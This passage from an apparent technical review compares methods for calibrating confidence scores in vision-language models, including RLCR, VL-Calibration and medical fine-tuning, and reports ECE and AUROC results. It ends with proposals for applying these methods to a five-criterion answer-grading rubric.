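|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| RLCR with one score | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Two scores, no target for visual confidence | 70.1% | 0.164 | 0.682 |
| Two scores with a visual target | 71.5% | 0.121 | 0.751 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |

In below-average responses, the full method also increases the penalty for each word of the description when the model was visually uncertain. RLCR accounts for most of the improvement in both measures. Training also raised accuracy by 19 points, which makes RLCR's effect on ECE look larger than it is. Splitting the score in two did not help until the visual part had its own target.

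The trained model's average confidence also fell from 0.834 to 0.218 when Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematical problems. It fell less with RLCR (from 0.937 to 0.532) and in the untrained model (from 0.926 to 0.698). The larger drop is an improvement, but a missing image is much easier to notice than a misread one. Yang and colleagues also found that the model's confidence responded only weakly to errors planted in its working.

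### Fine-tuning on medical images

Senoglu and colleagues also use altered inputs during training, but for medical questions. They test each question under four conditions, with the image present or absent and the text intact or altered. If confidence stays high without the image, the model is probably relying on the wording. The training penalises this and a Brier-style error. One additional term keeps the confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1, and another keeps the model's probabilities for its most likely answers close to their original values, so that learning to state confidence doesn't damage its medical knowledge.

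Senoglu and colleagues report that the method cut calibration error by at least 60% and improved discrimination by at least 26% for MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B, without reducing accuracy. If these are changes in the averages over the three benchmarks, MedGemma's ECE would fall from 0.42 to 0.17 or less, and its AUROC would rise from 0.55 to 0.69 or more. The scores would then be useful for choosing which answers to check first, but a doctor still couldn't rely on a high score.

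### What improves, and whether it lasts

| Method | Access needed | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting | Text | Somewhat better | Not compared |
| Challenges and a second model | Text | Better | Slightly better |
| Agreement among answers | Text | Not compared | Usually better |
| Combined signals | Token probabilities, marked answers | Much better | Mixed |
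| VAUQ | Model internals | Not a probability | Better |
| RLCR and VL-Calibration | Retraining | Much better | Better |
| Medical fine-tuning | Retraining | Much better | Better |

Calibration is the easier of the two to improve, because lowering every score is enough if a model is overconfident, but it is also easier to lose when the questions change. The last step of Dang and colleagues' method sets the average confidence equal to the accuracy on one set of questions. If the model answers 80% of those questions correctly but only 50% of questions about a new kind of image, its average confidence on the new questions will be too high unless the underlying signals fall by the same amount.

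The results for VL-Calibration show that the gains from training can be uneven. On MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, the 4B model's ECE fell from 0.561 to 0.042. On A-OKVQA's questions about photographs, it fell only from 0.022 to 0.017, and the 8B model's ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.059. The untrained models were already well calibrated on those questions, which left little room for improvement. AUROC on A-OKVQA did rise, from 0.584 to 0.695 for the smaller model and from 0.642 to 0.691 for the larger. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, AUROC barely changed on MM-Vet and GQA. These differences are a reason to test such a model on X-rays or shop receipts before using it on them.

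### Applying the methods to a rubric

None of these papers applies its method to the five-criterion rubric. Several of the methods would need only small changes, though.

The two-round prompt is the easiest to adapt. The model would describe the picture, state its confidence in the description, and then mark its answer on the five criteria. Its confidence in the description should mainly affect the marks for accuracy and evidence support, since doubt about the picture is no reason to lower the mark for clarity. A second, text-only model could check the marks for relevance and clarity but would have little basis for correcting the other three. The share of claims confirmed through reworded yes/no questions could replace the accuracy mark.

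The formula that combines signals could use the five marks as features. A program would learn from answers marked right or wrong how well each criterion predicts correctness, and could give clarity a weight of zero if it doesn't help. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results on text, learned combinations of self-ratings beat confidence alone and a plain average did worse, which suggests this is worth trying. The formula would produce a probability that the answer is right, not a measure of its overall quality.

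Hiding part of the image would be a good test of the evidence-support mark. A program could remove the patches the model attended to, then prompt the model for the five marks again on the same answer. The marks for accuracy and evidence support should drop, while those for relevance and clarity should stay about the same. If all five stay the same, the model probably wasn't using the picture to grade its answer.

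Retraining is the hardest method to extend to criteria such as completeness and clarity. RLCR uses only whether each answer was right, which gives no target for these criteria, so people would have to mark thousands of answers on them. Training only the combined score without these marks probably wouldn't work, since splitting one score into two without a separate target brought no benefit in VL-Calibration. The harmonic mean wouldn't carry over well either. It makes sense for seeing and reasoning because an answer is usually right only when both are, but a badly written answer can still be true.
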